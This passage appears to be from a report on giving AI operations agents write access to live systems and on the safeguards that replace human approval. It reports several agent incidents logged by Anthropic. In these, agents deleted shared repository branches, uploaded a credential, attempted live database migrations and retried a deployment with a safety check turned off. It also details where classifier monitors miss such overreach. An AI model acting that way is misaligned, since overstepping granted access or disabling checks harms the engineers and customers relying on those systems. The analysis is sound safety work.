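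Google has thus explained why it needs agents to act but has not yet published evidence that they do so reliably. In a companion post, Malesevic and Heiser, who co-wrote the paper, say the possible benefits include lower operating costs, less repetitive work for engineers, and faster, better decisions. They also see no need to replace conventional automation that already works, so the agents will mostly take over work that engineers still do by hand. Much of that work was probably too varied to script.

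The same pressure affects code review. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that reading every line of four to ten times as much code would tire reviewers, who would start approving changes without checking them. They want engineers to approve designs and specifications before an AI writes the code, and a separate AI to write the tests. When Google automated cluster setup, it had already moved from approving each action to approving the software that performed it. If engineers review only the software's specification, approval moves another step away from the live system.

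Google also expects engineers to need different skills. It considers artificially preserving manual skills "counterproductive" when manual work can't keep up, and wants engineers to set limits for agents and check their test data. But at L3, people still have to handle incidents that no prepared action will fix, and they will have had little practice on easier ones. Bainbridge warned of the same problem for industrial operators.

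### What Google has measured

Google's published results come from tools that leave the decision to an engineer. One of them, Incident Hypothesis, suggests a likely cause and ways to check it. Google compared incidents with and without this help and found that it cut the average time to mitigation by 10 percent. Another tool builds a dashboard for each incident from the most relevant measurements, past incidents and instructions. The dashboard tool cut the time to mitigation by about 44 percent for the incidents it supports.

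The 44 percent figure is harder to interpret. Google doesn't say it comes from a controlled test, and the supported incidents may be the better-understood ones, since product teams have to write many of the checks the dashboards run. Engineers can also start a fix directly from a dashboard, so some of the saving may come from faster fixes rather than faster diagnosis.

Google gives no comparable figure for AI Operator. It reports that the agent has "successfully run across thousands of incidents", but a run can end in a wrong diagnosis, as it did in one of the paper's two examples. Google doesn't report how often AI Operator acted alone, or how often those actions fixed the problem or made it worse.

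It also doesn't compare incidents where AI Operator acted alone with similar ones where it waited for approval. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much time removing approval saves. If better diagnosis has already cut an hour-long incident to 34 minutes, and an engineer takes two of those minutes to approve the fix, removing approval saves only those two minutes.

### Mistakes by agents with write access

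Anthropic has disclosed more about its agents' mistakes. Claude Code can edit code and run commands, and Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehavior. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster. An agent also tried to run migrations, which change how a database is organized, on a live database.

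Anthropic attributes all three to the model being "overeager" and taking initiative that the user hadn't intended. Only the deletion clearly destroyed something, and Anthropic doesn't say how much damage the three did or whether anyone recovered the branches.

Anthropic has also published examples adapted from the log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches in the shared repository, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In a third, a deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with the check turned off.

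Older automation tended to fail while doing a task it was built to do. Engineers built GitHub's failover software to move databases and could test when it did so, but it moved one at the wrong time. Claude Code's engineers didn't build it to delete a colleague's job, and they can't test every harmful combination of commands.

Anthropic's cases aren't isolated. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) mentions dozens of published stories about agents leaking customer data and deleting critical databases or taking them offline. Such stories show that agents can do serious damage but not how often they do.

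### A classifier as the approver

Anthropic's remedy was to add an automatic check rather than more human approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and decides whether the agent may take an action. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers, so the classifier doesn't check every action.

| Tier | Actions | Check before the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule | None |
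| 2 | Editing files inside the project folder | None, but the user can review the edits later through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder | The classifier |

When auto mode recognises a user's broad permission rules, it suspends them, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. For these users, auto mode adds a check they didn't have before.

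The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision. The classifier applies more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, turning off logging or deploying software to a live system. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to make a change.

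Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Human reviewers usually see those explanations and can be misled by them, as some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study were.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the session.

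Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of them. Users would therefore see few interruptions, but the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first would have stopped.

The classifier missed nine (17 percent) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on it.

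The classifier did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, missing 5.7 percent. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Consent is hard for people to judge too, because it depends on what the user meant.

Whether a 17 percent miss rate is acceptable depends on who would otherwise check the changes. In the earlier example of routing changes, 1 percent of proposals were bad and each bad one cost $1 million, so the average loss without a check was $10,000 per change. A classifier that missed 17 percent of the bad changes would leave $1,700 of that loss. A human reviewer who costs $155 per change would need to catch about 85 percent of them to beat the classifier on total cost, or about 72 percent if the classifier's true miss rate were 30 percent.

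Few groups of reviewers in the experiments did that well, and none reached 85 percent, though a specialist who reviews two routing changes a week might do better. Anthropic also tested its classifier mainly on programming work, so the classifier's miss rate on network changes could be quite different.

Anthropic similarly considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. It warns that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so the warning now also applies to people who never chose auto mode.

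### What cloud vendors' agents may do by default

Many companies will get an operations agent from their cloud provider instead of building one. AWS and Microsoft both start their agents with little or no write access and let customers add more, but they treat approval differently.

| | AWS Ops Agent (formerly AWS DevOps Agent) | Azure SRE Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access at the start | Read-only actions | None until the customer assigns resources, then mostly read-only |
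| How a customer enables changes | Registers a role with write permissions and turns on agent actions | Grants write permissions to the agent's identity |
| Approval of infrastructure changes | Required for every change | Depends on the run mode |
| Refused even with approval | Deleting resources, changing certain permission limits, passing permissions to another service | Deleting resources, changing resources with a read-only lock |

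AWS announced its operations agent in December 2025, along with a programming agent called Kiro and a security agent. AWS's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025) promised agents that could work for "hours or days without constant intervention". But the operations agent could only investigate and recommend, because its tools couldn't alter a customer's resources, except to open tickets and support cases.

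AWS presented this limit as a security measure. The agent reads logs and other data where an attacker could plant instructions, but without write access it can't carry out an instruction to damage the infrastructure.

The limit lasted less than nine months. The agent's public preview ended on 30 March 2026, according to AWS. On 23 June, AWS created a set of permissions for "operator-approved mutations", described in *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. On 25 August, AWS announced "directed actions" in *What's new*. These let an operator ask the agent to carry out an operation. Actions that create or modify resources are off by default.

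Takayama (2026) tested the feature that week in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The ready-made role, which Takayama found rather broad, covers almost every AWS service except those that manage accounts and identities. But the role only sets an upper limit on permissions. Each time an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation, which must also be on AWS's list of supported actions.

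Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways and asked the agent to repair it. The agent diagnosed both faults. The first repair needed a new firewall rule so that a database could accept connections again. The agent planned the repair, but AWS blocked it because adding such a rule wasn't on the agent's list of permitted actions. The second repair needed a new network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama clicked "Approve", and the application recovered.

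AWS has thus moved its agent from L1 to L2, and the operator who approves changes may now also have to recognise harmful proposals caused by an attacker's planted instructions. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment rarely noticed a compromised agent. If the operator misses a harmful proposal, the damage is limited because AWS's agent does not delete resources.

According to AWS's *Document history*, on 20 November AWS expanded the agent's directed actions to GitHub and four other outside services that store code or manage incidents. On 2 December it published instructions for running a repair plan in stages, stopping it, and reversing its changes.

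Customers can also combine agents so that a read-only one contributes to live changes. AWS demonstrated this by passing the operations agent's repair plan to Kiro, which edits the code and submits the edit for review. The only step that needs a person is approving the edit, after which the system deploys it automatically. An organization that checks each agent's permissions separately could miss how much the two can do together.

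### Two settings on Azure

Microsoft already lets customers allow its agent to act without approval. The agent starts with no access, and customers who assign resources to it usually begin with the Reader level. Microsoft says the agent can't act at that level until the customer grants write permissions. Microsoft recommends starting with a single resource and granting access to a whole subscription only for development and testing.

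The Reader level does include a little write access. Microsoft assigns every agent a role that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings across the subscription. An agent can't take a server down with this access, but if it closed a genuine alert by mistake, engineers could miss a fault. Resolve AI, which sells a competing agent, is stricter about a similar action. It requires approval to silence an alert, even though its *Mitigation Actions* rates this as low-risk because users can undo it at any time.

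Azure's default run modes are less restrictive than its default permissions. The agent as a whole defaults to Review, which requires approval for infrastructure changes. But Microsoft sets each new incident response plan and scheduled task to Autonomous, and a plan's setting overrides the agent's. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so customers have to change the plan's default to follow its advice.

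This makes little difference while the agent has only Reader access, because it must ask an administrator before changing the infrastructure. Suppose a company then grants it write access, intending it to restart servers only after an engineer approves. If nobody has changed the response plan from Autonomous to Review, the agent will restart servers without asking, and the company may have removed the approval step without anyone deciding to.

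On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that lets customers rely less on human approval. It turns a company's rules for an agent into mathematical logic and checks that the agent can't break them. Wheatley reports that most businesses keep people in the loop for critical decisions, but many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation. A proof can cover only the rules a company has written, and the researchers who automated cooling plants found it hard to write a complete set. Three months before announcing Greenlight, AWS gave its own operations agent write access but required a person to approve every change.

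## Which safeguards survive when approval is removed?

When an organization lets an agent act without approval, its other safeguards have to catch the mistakes a reviewer might have caught. Some of those safeguards may have looked adequate only because a person was also checking. The organization can judge each one by its cost, its independence and how it performs during a failure.

An agent may make thousands of changes a day, so if a safeguard takes a person's time for each change, the organization will come under pressure to rush it or drop it.

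A safeguard is independent if it doesn't tend to be wrong at the same time as the software it checks. Suppose an agent makes one bad change in 100 and a checker misses one bad change in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one change in 1,000 is bad and gets through. If the agent's errors all come from a faulty sensor that the checker also reads, the checker may miss them all, leaving the rate at one in 100.

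A safeguard also has to work when part of the system is broken. An emergency stop is little use if it sends its command over the network that has failed.

| Safeguard | Does its cost stay low as actions multiply? | Is it independent of the software it checks? | Does it work during a failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each action | No | Partly, since reviewers often rely on the agent's account | Poorly, if many requests arrive at once |
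| Read-only credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the agent can't repair anything |
| Separate agent identities | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't borrow a person's login | Yes, if the login system still works |
| Invariant checks | Yes | Only if the checker has its own data | Yes, if the data is current |
| Dry runs | Yes, if software reads the results | Partly, since the tool may predict its own effects | Less well, because conditions keep changing |
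| Rate limits | Yes | Yes, if something outside the agent enforces them | Yes, but they can slow a repair |
| Staged rollout | Yes in labour, but each change takes longer | Yes, if separate measurements decide when to continue | Only for faults that appear in an early stage |
| Rollback | Yes for settings, often not for data | Usually | Not for effects outside the system |
| Logs | Cheap to keep, expensive to read | Yes, if the agent can't edit them | They help with diagnosis but stop nothing |
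| Emergency stop | Yes | Only if it avoids the systems it may have to stop | It prevents further harm but repairs nothing |
| Staff who can run the system by hand | No | Yes | Yes, if they have practised and their tools work |

### Credentials, identities and logs

Read-only credentials do best on all three tests, because an agent without write access can't directly break the system, even when it is wrong. Google uses them for AI Alert, which spends about two minutes gathering evidence about an alert before an engineer or AI Operator deals with it. But read-only credentials protect only the work that remains advisory.

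An agent with write access needs its own identity. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google's agents must not use their developers' standing permissions, because one mistaken instruction could then bring down a service worldwide. Google instead gives an agent the permissions for a task when it needs them. This separation also lets staff cut off an agent during an outage without locking out the engineers who are fixing it. Separate identities don't help when an agent makes a bad decision within its permissions.

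Google also keeps a complete, unalterable record of what each agent does. Such a record should also cover the software around the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 26 of the 58 runs in one set, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Earlier human labellers had mostly blamed a different agent for the failures.

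### Statesman: a checker in place of an approver

By 2014, Microsoft had built Statesman, a system in which programs could only propose changes to a network and another program decided whether to accept them. Microsoft built it because programs that were safe individually could cause an outage together.

Suppose a group of racks connects to the rest of a data centre through switches A and B. One program shuts down A because the switch is corrupting packets, and another turns off B to upgrade its firmware. Each program assumes the other switch is working, so together they cut off the racks. A person approving either request alone might have seen nothing wrong.

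Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Network-State Management Service*, considered combining all the programs into one, or having each program take account of the others' plans. They rejected both as too complex, because every new program would mean retesting or changing the old ones. Statesman instead keeps three descriptions of the network:

- The observed state is the latest information about the real network, such as which links are up.
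- A proposed state contains the changes that one program wants.
- The target state contains the changes that Statesman has accepted and is carrying out.

Programs read the observed state and write proposals. Only a component called the updater sends commands to the switches, and it works from the difference between the observed and target states. The checker decides what enters the target state:

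1. It reads the observed and target states, and suspends any accepted change that has become impossible or unsafe.
2. It takes the next proposal and removes any parts that can no longer apply, such as a new setting for a link that has since gone down.
3. It resolves conflicts between the proposal and changes it has already accepted.
4. It works out what the network would look like with the proposal added, and tests that network against the invariants.
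5. If the network passes, the checker adds the proposal to the target state. Otherwise it rejects the proposal and records the reason, so that the program can try something else.

Some conflicts are hard to see because the programs change different settings. A traffic program may try to route data through a switch while an upgrade program tries to replace the switch's firmware. Statesman therefore models the dependencies between settings. Routing depends on the switch's configuration, which depends on its firmware, which depends on its power. Because Statesman tracks these dependencies, the traffic program only needs to check whether it can currently change the route.

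When two programs propose different values for the same setting, Statesman normally keeps the newer one. On the network between data centres, it uses locks instead. To upgrade a router there, the upgrade program takes a high-priority lock on it. The traffic program then can't get its usual low-priority lock, so it moves its traffic elsewhere. Once the traffic has fallen to zero, the upgrade program proposes the new firmware, then releases the lock when the upgrade is done. Without Statesman, the operators of the two programs would have to agree on a maintenance window and watch the upgrade closely. The traffic program was still a pilot when Sun and colleagues described it.

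### Upgrading 40 switches

Statesman had two invariants. The connectivity invariant required a physical path between every pair of racks in a data centre, and from every rack to the routers that lead outside. The capacity invariant required at least 99 percent of rack pairs to keep at least half their capacity, meaning the most traffic that could flow between them when every link was working.

Invariants can be too strict as well as too loose. A rule that every switch must stay on would have prevented every firmware upgrade.

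Sun and colleagues show how the capacity invariant applied during an upgrade of 40 switches. Four of the switches connected each of ten groups of racks, called pods, to the rest of the data centre. The upgrade program handled one pod at a time and kept proposing to upgrade another switch in it until Statesman rejected a proposal.

In each of the first three pods, Statesman let the upgrade program upgrade two switches at once, since the other two could carry half the normal traffic. Then the program that looks for faulty links found one in pod 4, between rack 1 and switch 1, and shut it down. That left rack 1 with three of its four links, or 75 percent of its capacity. The table shows what the checker could then allow.

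| Switches off in pod 4 | Switches that rack 1 can still use | Rack 1's capacity | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 50% | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 25% | No |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 50% | Yes |

Rack 1 already could not use switch 1, so turning the switch off did not affect that rack. Statesman therefore allowed switches 1 and 2 to be upgraded together, then 3, then 4. The upgrade returned to its normal speed in pod 5. Neither program had information about the other, and no person had to notice that a repair in one part of the network affected the upgrade schedule.

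Statesman's checker adds little delay. One round of checking took between 0.5 and 7.6 seconds in most of the data centres. In a test that timed the process from reading a link's high error rate to shutting the link down, the checker took only 0.28 percent of the total time. Sending the commands to the switch took more than half.

The checker is also independent of the programs' reasoning, because it tests the resulting network regardless of why a program proposed the change. But it relies on the same observed state as the programs.

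Statesman handled several failures during a later upgrade of about 250 switches. One switch had no free memory for the new firmware, and Statesman retried for four hours until the upgrade succeeded. Engineers took another switch out of service after its upgrade, reset it to its factory firmware by hand and put it back. Statesman detected that the firmware didn't match the target state and upgraded the switch again.

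Sun and colleagues present this as a success, and in this case it probably was. But if an engineer changed a setting by hand during an emergency, the software could change it back. Staff need a way to change the target state or suspend the updater, and they need to remember to use it.

By the time of their conference talk, Sun and colleagues had run Statesman for ten months in ten data centres with 20,000 devices. Their experience shows that a checker can replace an approver in regular operation. They don't report how many bad changes Statesman stopped or let through, so we can't tell how much safer the checker is.

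### Google's gateway for agents

Google applies a similar idea to AI agents. Its agent, AI Operator, can't run commands directly on live systems. It sends a request to a gateway called Actus, which determines whether and how to carry it out. For example, the agent might request to stop sending users to a cell, a group of machines in one location, because the service there is failing.

Actus shows the agent which tools it may use. The agent chooses the one that moves traffic away from a cell, and Actus fills in the details to produce a specific plan. Google requires every tool that agents use to support a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out.

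Actus then does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for actions in progress that might conflict with it. Google also requires a check that the remaining cells have enough capacity and a limit on the rate of such actions across all its systems. The same checks apply to requests from people.

The next step is a risk assessment based on current releases, other incidents, the time of day and how much more unreliability the service can tolerate. Moving traffic away from a cell may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at the regional peak. If the risk is too high, or the system is in an unusual state, Actus withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the plan to an engineer for approval. Otherwise, Actus carries out the plan and keeps checking whether it worked.

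If agents start making an outage worse, engineers can still stop them all with the "Red Button".

This design reduces the work of approval by asking for it only when the risk is high. It also separates the agent, whose behaviour is hard to predict, from fixed rules that engineers can test. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want these rules to stay the same however quickly the models improve.

Returning to human approval has the same weakness here as in grid-switching software, because a large outage can make many actions risky at once. Google doesn't say what happens if nobody answers an approval request, how it calculates the risk score or how often the score misses a dangerous action.

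### How a checker can approve a bad change

The simplest way for a harmful change to pass the automated checks is that nobody wrote the rule it breaks. Statesman's two invariants were deliberately limited to the physical layout and did not cover routing. A program could therefore have set routes that sent traffic in circles while every rack remained connected. Sun and colleagues suggest that other networks might add an invariant to prevent such loops.

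An invariant can also permit more harm than it appears to. In a data centre with 1,000 racks, just under 1 percent of rack pairs include at least one of any given five racks. All five could therefore fall below half their normal capacity without breaking Statesman's 99 percent rule, as long as they stayed connected, even if they held all of one customer's servers.

Google's check for an open incident has a similar gap. It can stop an agent that acts for no reason, but an open incident doesn't show that the proposed action will help.

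A check can also be correct when the software makes it but out of date by the time the change takes effect, as happened when AWS's software applied an old plan to DynamoDB. Statesman reduces this risk by rechecking accepted changes in every round. A dry run has the same weakness, because a prediction made at 5:55 PM may be wrong if traffic peaks at 6:00.

Failures are hardest to prevent when the agent and the checker rely on the same faulty data. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines reports on every major outage from 2019 to 2024 in a large network that links a cloud company's data centres. The most common cause, behind more than a third of the outages, was wrong input to the software that chooses routes.

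In one case, after a faulty update, the programs that map the network stopped waiting for every router to reply, so their map lacked about a third of the real capacity. The routing software calculated the best routes for that map, but those routes had too little capacity for the traffic, and the network slowed down. Existing checks would have rejected an empty map or one with an empty region, but this map had some capacity in every region, so it passed.

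Krentsel and colleagues built a separate checker that compares the network map and traffic estimate with the routers' own counters. The data leaving one end of a link should match the data arriving at the other, so a single wrong counter will not match its neighbours. An error in the map or the traffic estimate produces mismatches with counters all along the affected routes.

The researchers kept this checker simple and separate from the control software so that the two wouldn't share bugs. In a four-week trial on the working network, it caught the only known case of wrong input and raised no false alarms in normal operation. One case is too few to estimate how often it would miss wrong input. The absence of false alarms matters because, for a controller that runs every five minutes, even a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about three a day, and staff might start to ignore them.

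As a similar protection, Google's data centre checked the cooling controller's instructions against separate constraints. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a gateway that measures spare capacity itself instead of relying on the dashboard the agent read.

People can also misconfigure the checker itself. Since 2009, Google has run a service that checks automated actions. Perot and Schulman say that the service has tests for its rules and its own emergency stop, and that Google introduces changes to it slowly. Staff can override a rule, for example to install an urgent security fix faster, but the override expires automatically, which makes a temporary exception less likely to become permanent.

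An organization also has to decide whether agents may keep acting when the checker is down. If they continue, their actions go unchecked, but stopping them also halts automatic repairs. Stopping is probably the better default where the system can run unattended for a while, as DynamoDB's address records could.

### Rate limits and staged rollout

As an example of a rate limit, Perot and Schulman suggest retiring at most 1 percent of a data centre's load balancers per hour. At that rate, a script wrongly marking them all as retired would take about two days to reach half of them.

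Their service can also limit how many machines are out of action at once, or stop approving a type of action that has recently caused damage. For instance, it can refuse further rack switch upgrades if the last few failed, even when the cause is unknown.

A rate limit has to apply to all agents together. If ten agents may each retire 1 percent of the machines in an hour, they could retire 10 percent between them. Rate limits also give little protection against a single action with a large effect, such as a network-wide routing change.

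A dry run can still catch an action that is too large if a program checks the result against a limit. A dry run of Cloudflare's faulty clean-up task would have listed all 4,306 address blocks that customers had brought to its network. With no person reading that list, an automatic rule such as "never delete more than 20 at once" would have been needed to stop the task. Cloudflare says an engineer was able to stop it after about 1,100 blocks because it worked through them gradually. The company has since planned an automatic stop for changes that happen too fast or too broadly.

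A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the system first and extends it if nothing goes wrong. Microsoft's upgrade of 250 switches began with 25 percent of them and took about 100 hours in total. This suits planned work, but an agent trying to end an outage can't wait that long.

A staged rollout can also fail because the early stages may not trigger the fault. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, which checks quotas and policies for its cloud services. It introduced the new code region by region, and nothing went wrong because no policy yet used the faulty part. On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. According to the report that Willison (2025) quotes, the policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed worldwide.

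Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout. Google had rolled out the code in stages, but not the data that triggered it. Google now plans to roll out such data gradually too, and Hochstein asks whether the resulting differences between regions could cause a new kind of outage.

Cloudflare has made a similar change since its own global outages in late 2025. Most of its internal configuration changes now go out in stages, and software reverses them if measurements get worse. Changes to the system that runs customers' programs reach free customers first. Cloudflare reports starting more than 50 of these staged rollouts in one week, so staging can take little labour when software monitors the results. Papapanagiotou and colleagues still expect the usual waiting periods to become a bottleneck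 as AI writes more code, and want to replace those periods with faster automatic tests.

### What rollback can't undo

Rollback often makes people comfortable with letting software act, because it suggests that mistakes are temporary. Mistakes in settings often are temporary. When a mobile network restores an old handover threshold, the change leaves little behind except a few badly served calls.

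Software releases are harder to reverse. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers used rollback to mitigate 15.2 percent of the incidents it covered. An organization therefore can't rely on rollback alone. Many incidents have no recent change to reverse, so the low share doesn't mean that rollback works badly.

*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, describes a release that was "safe and easy to rollback" because it contained a single change. Rolling back a release with many changes also removes the good ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI speeds up development, because returning to an old version could remove dozens of later changes, including security fixes. They recommend switches that turn off one faulty feature, and AI tools that write a repair quickly.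 Those repairs would be new changes made under pressure, so they would need the same checks as any other change.

*Failures and Fixes* also points out that rollback doesn't restore all of a system's stored data. In Cloudflare's outage, an engineer stopped the clean-up task at 18:46, but the last customers didn't recover until 23:03. Many customers could restore their own service by announcing their addresses again. But for about 300 address blocks, the task had also removed settings from Cloudflare's servers, and engineers had to restore those settings by hand.

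For AI agents, "rollback" can mean restoring the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, or undoing an effect on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any of these, and even fewer offered a way to undo outside effects.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's memory would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Most of these agents were answering research questions, and an AI model classified the failures, so the proportions could be quite different for network repair.

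The underlying problem does carry over to AI agents. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company was supposed to ask a colleague for information. It renamed its account to the colleague's name, then messaged the wrong person and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed. A restored agent can also repeat an action that already took effect, such as a payment. Ordinary software avoids this by labelling each request so that the receiver can ignore duplicates, but an agent may write the request differently the second time.

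*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for standard ways to reverse agents' actions, but notes that nobody can undo physical harm and that users may monitor their agents less carefully if they think they can reverse mistakes. An organization should test rollback for each kind of action before it removes approval, and continue to check actions that fail the test before they run.

### Emergency stops

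Google had prepared an emergency stop for the new feature in Service Control. According to the copy of Google's report on the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, the stop was ready to send out about 25 minutes after the crashes began and had reached every region by about 40 minutes. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page for customers.

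Even a stop that works takes time to use and may leave a difficult recovery. Stopping an agent in the middle of a repair can also be risky. If it has moved traffic off one link but not yet opened another, a pause could leave the network worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. Google requires agents' actions to be easy to interrupt, but interrupting them is safe only if the system can stay for a while in the state each step leaves behind.

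The stop also must not depend on whatever has failed. Cloudflare's engineers reach their tools through Cloudflare's own security products, so a failure of its network could lock them out. Only a few people had emergency access, and it covered a limited set of tools. The company has since built backup access for 18 important services. Richard describes a similar problem in Facebook's 2021 outage, when the fault that cut off its data centres also affected its engineers' internal tools.

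### Should people keep practising?

An emergency stop relies on people being able to take over. But Google considers it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and there is a good case for that view. If agents handle thousands of routine faults a day, a team that had practised every repair still couldn't fix them all by hand, and the practice would take time away from improving the checks.

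Google's earlier book supports the opposing case. It warns, as Bainbridge did, that people lose their skills when software does the work, and it recommends regular drills.

Cloudflare has taken that approach. In April 2026, more than 200 of its staff practised using the emergency access routes to build the "muscle memory" they would need under pressure. Two months earlier, its engineers had to restore those 300 address blocks by hand.

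None of these sources measures how quickly operations engineers lose their skills, or whether drills shorten outages. The evidence that skills fade comes mainly from industrial control and from engineers' experience. Google's argument for letting some skills fade is a judgement about how engineers should best use their time.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an organization needs only a few people who can find a fault without the agent's help, freeze the system in a safe state and restore the most important services. They don't have to be able to do all of the software's work. Google's own design depends on such people to approve the riskiest actions, which Actus sends to them, and to handle the incidents that agents can't resolve. An engineer who has never moved traffic away from a cell may find it hard to judge whether doing so at the evening peak is safe.

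An organization can test whether its engineers can still manage without its agents by pausing the agents for an hour in a quiet period and giving the engineers a realistic fault to handle. If the engineers can't handle it, pressing the Red Button in a real outage would stop the agents and leave nobody able to do the agents' work.

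## Will AI agents that may only propose changes be given write access?

The history of older automation suggests a simple argument about propose-only agents:

1. Operators gave earlier software more authority as decisions multiplied and delay became more expensive.
2. Companies that use AI agents face the same pressures.
3. Many of these companies will therefore let their agents change live systems, starting with routine actions that someone can reverse.

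The conclusion covers both L2, where an agent makes a change after a person approves it, and L3, where it needs no approval. AWS has already moved its operations agent to L2, and Google's agent acts alone on minor incidents. It is less certain how many other agents will stop needing approval, and for which actions.

### How well the older cases fit

The first premise is mostly right about timing, since a backlog, a deadline or a time limit usually came before the change. But pressure didn't always lead to more authority, and some radio engineers still tune their networks by hand. The best-documented cases also come from companies that chose to automate and then wrote about it. A company that considered removing approval and decided against it would rarely publish that decision.

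Few of these cases began with advice. Google's cooling software is the clearest example of a program that gave good advice and was then given control. The cases are therefore better evidence that companies automate repetitive work than that advisory software tends to gain authority.

AWS and Microsoft both let customers widen their agents' authority, which is more direct evidence, though few customers may use those settings.

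### Volume without urgency

The second premise combines two pressures that don't always occur together. The California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 to take transmission equipment out. Analysts spend a total of about 40 hours reviewing each day's requests, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

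Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes AI agents that now go through more than 500 requests for the next day each night, in under eight minutes. They check each request's effects on the grid model and the market, compare it with past outages, and flag anything unusual before the reviewers start work. The reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the agents, and gives no figures for how often the agents miss a problem.

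The grid operator has a lot to review but little urgency, because planning for some outages starts 90 to 120 days ahead. It can use agents to speed up review without removing it. Companies that fix live faults have less choice, because the faults keep affecting customers while an engineer reads the proposal.

Pressure also varies by industry. The Decoder reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, while no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Much of the experience with agents therefore comes from work where version control can reverse many mistakes, and practices that suit programmers may not suit a power company's control room.

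Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but that is the agent's running time, not a person's working time, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A 50 percent success rate is also far too low for unattended changes to a live network. Later models are more capable, but an organization deciding whether to remove approval needs to know how often an agent fails at the particular task rather than the length of the longest task it can sometimes finish.

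### How agents differ from older software

Older software mostly chose from a short list of actions, such as restarting a port or disabling a link, whereas an agent can write a command that nobody has seen before. The main difficulty is that scripts have no fixed form, not that there are so many of them. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested considered about 100,000 actions every five minutes, but each was a set of values for known settings, so it could check them all against the same limits. An agent that writes three-command scripts from a set of 50 commands can produce 125,000 of them, even before choosing which files and machines to apply them to, and two scripts that differ by one word can have completely different effects.

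Companies can remove much of this difference by also giving agents a short list of prepared tools, as Google does with its gateway. An agent that can only choose from such a list acts much like older automation, however it reasons, so the argument from history applies much better to restricted agents than to unrestricted ones. But a restricted agent, like older software, can't make unusual repairs. In Takayama's test, AWS's list ruled out one of the two repairs.

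Attackers can also plant instructions in the text an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A clean track record gives little assurance against such attacks, because the 3/n rule assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and an attacker can choose a case unlike any of them.

Nine government agencies from seven countries give advice on this in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC), which NSA (2025) announced in December. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as those in a power station or a water plant. The agencies encourage operators to send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI lasting access back in. This works well for advisory software, but an agent with write access needs a way in, so it can't have the same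 protection.

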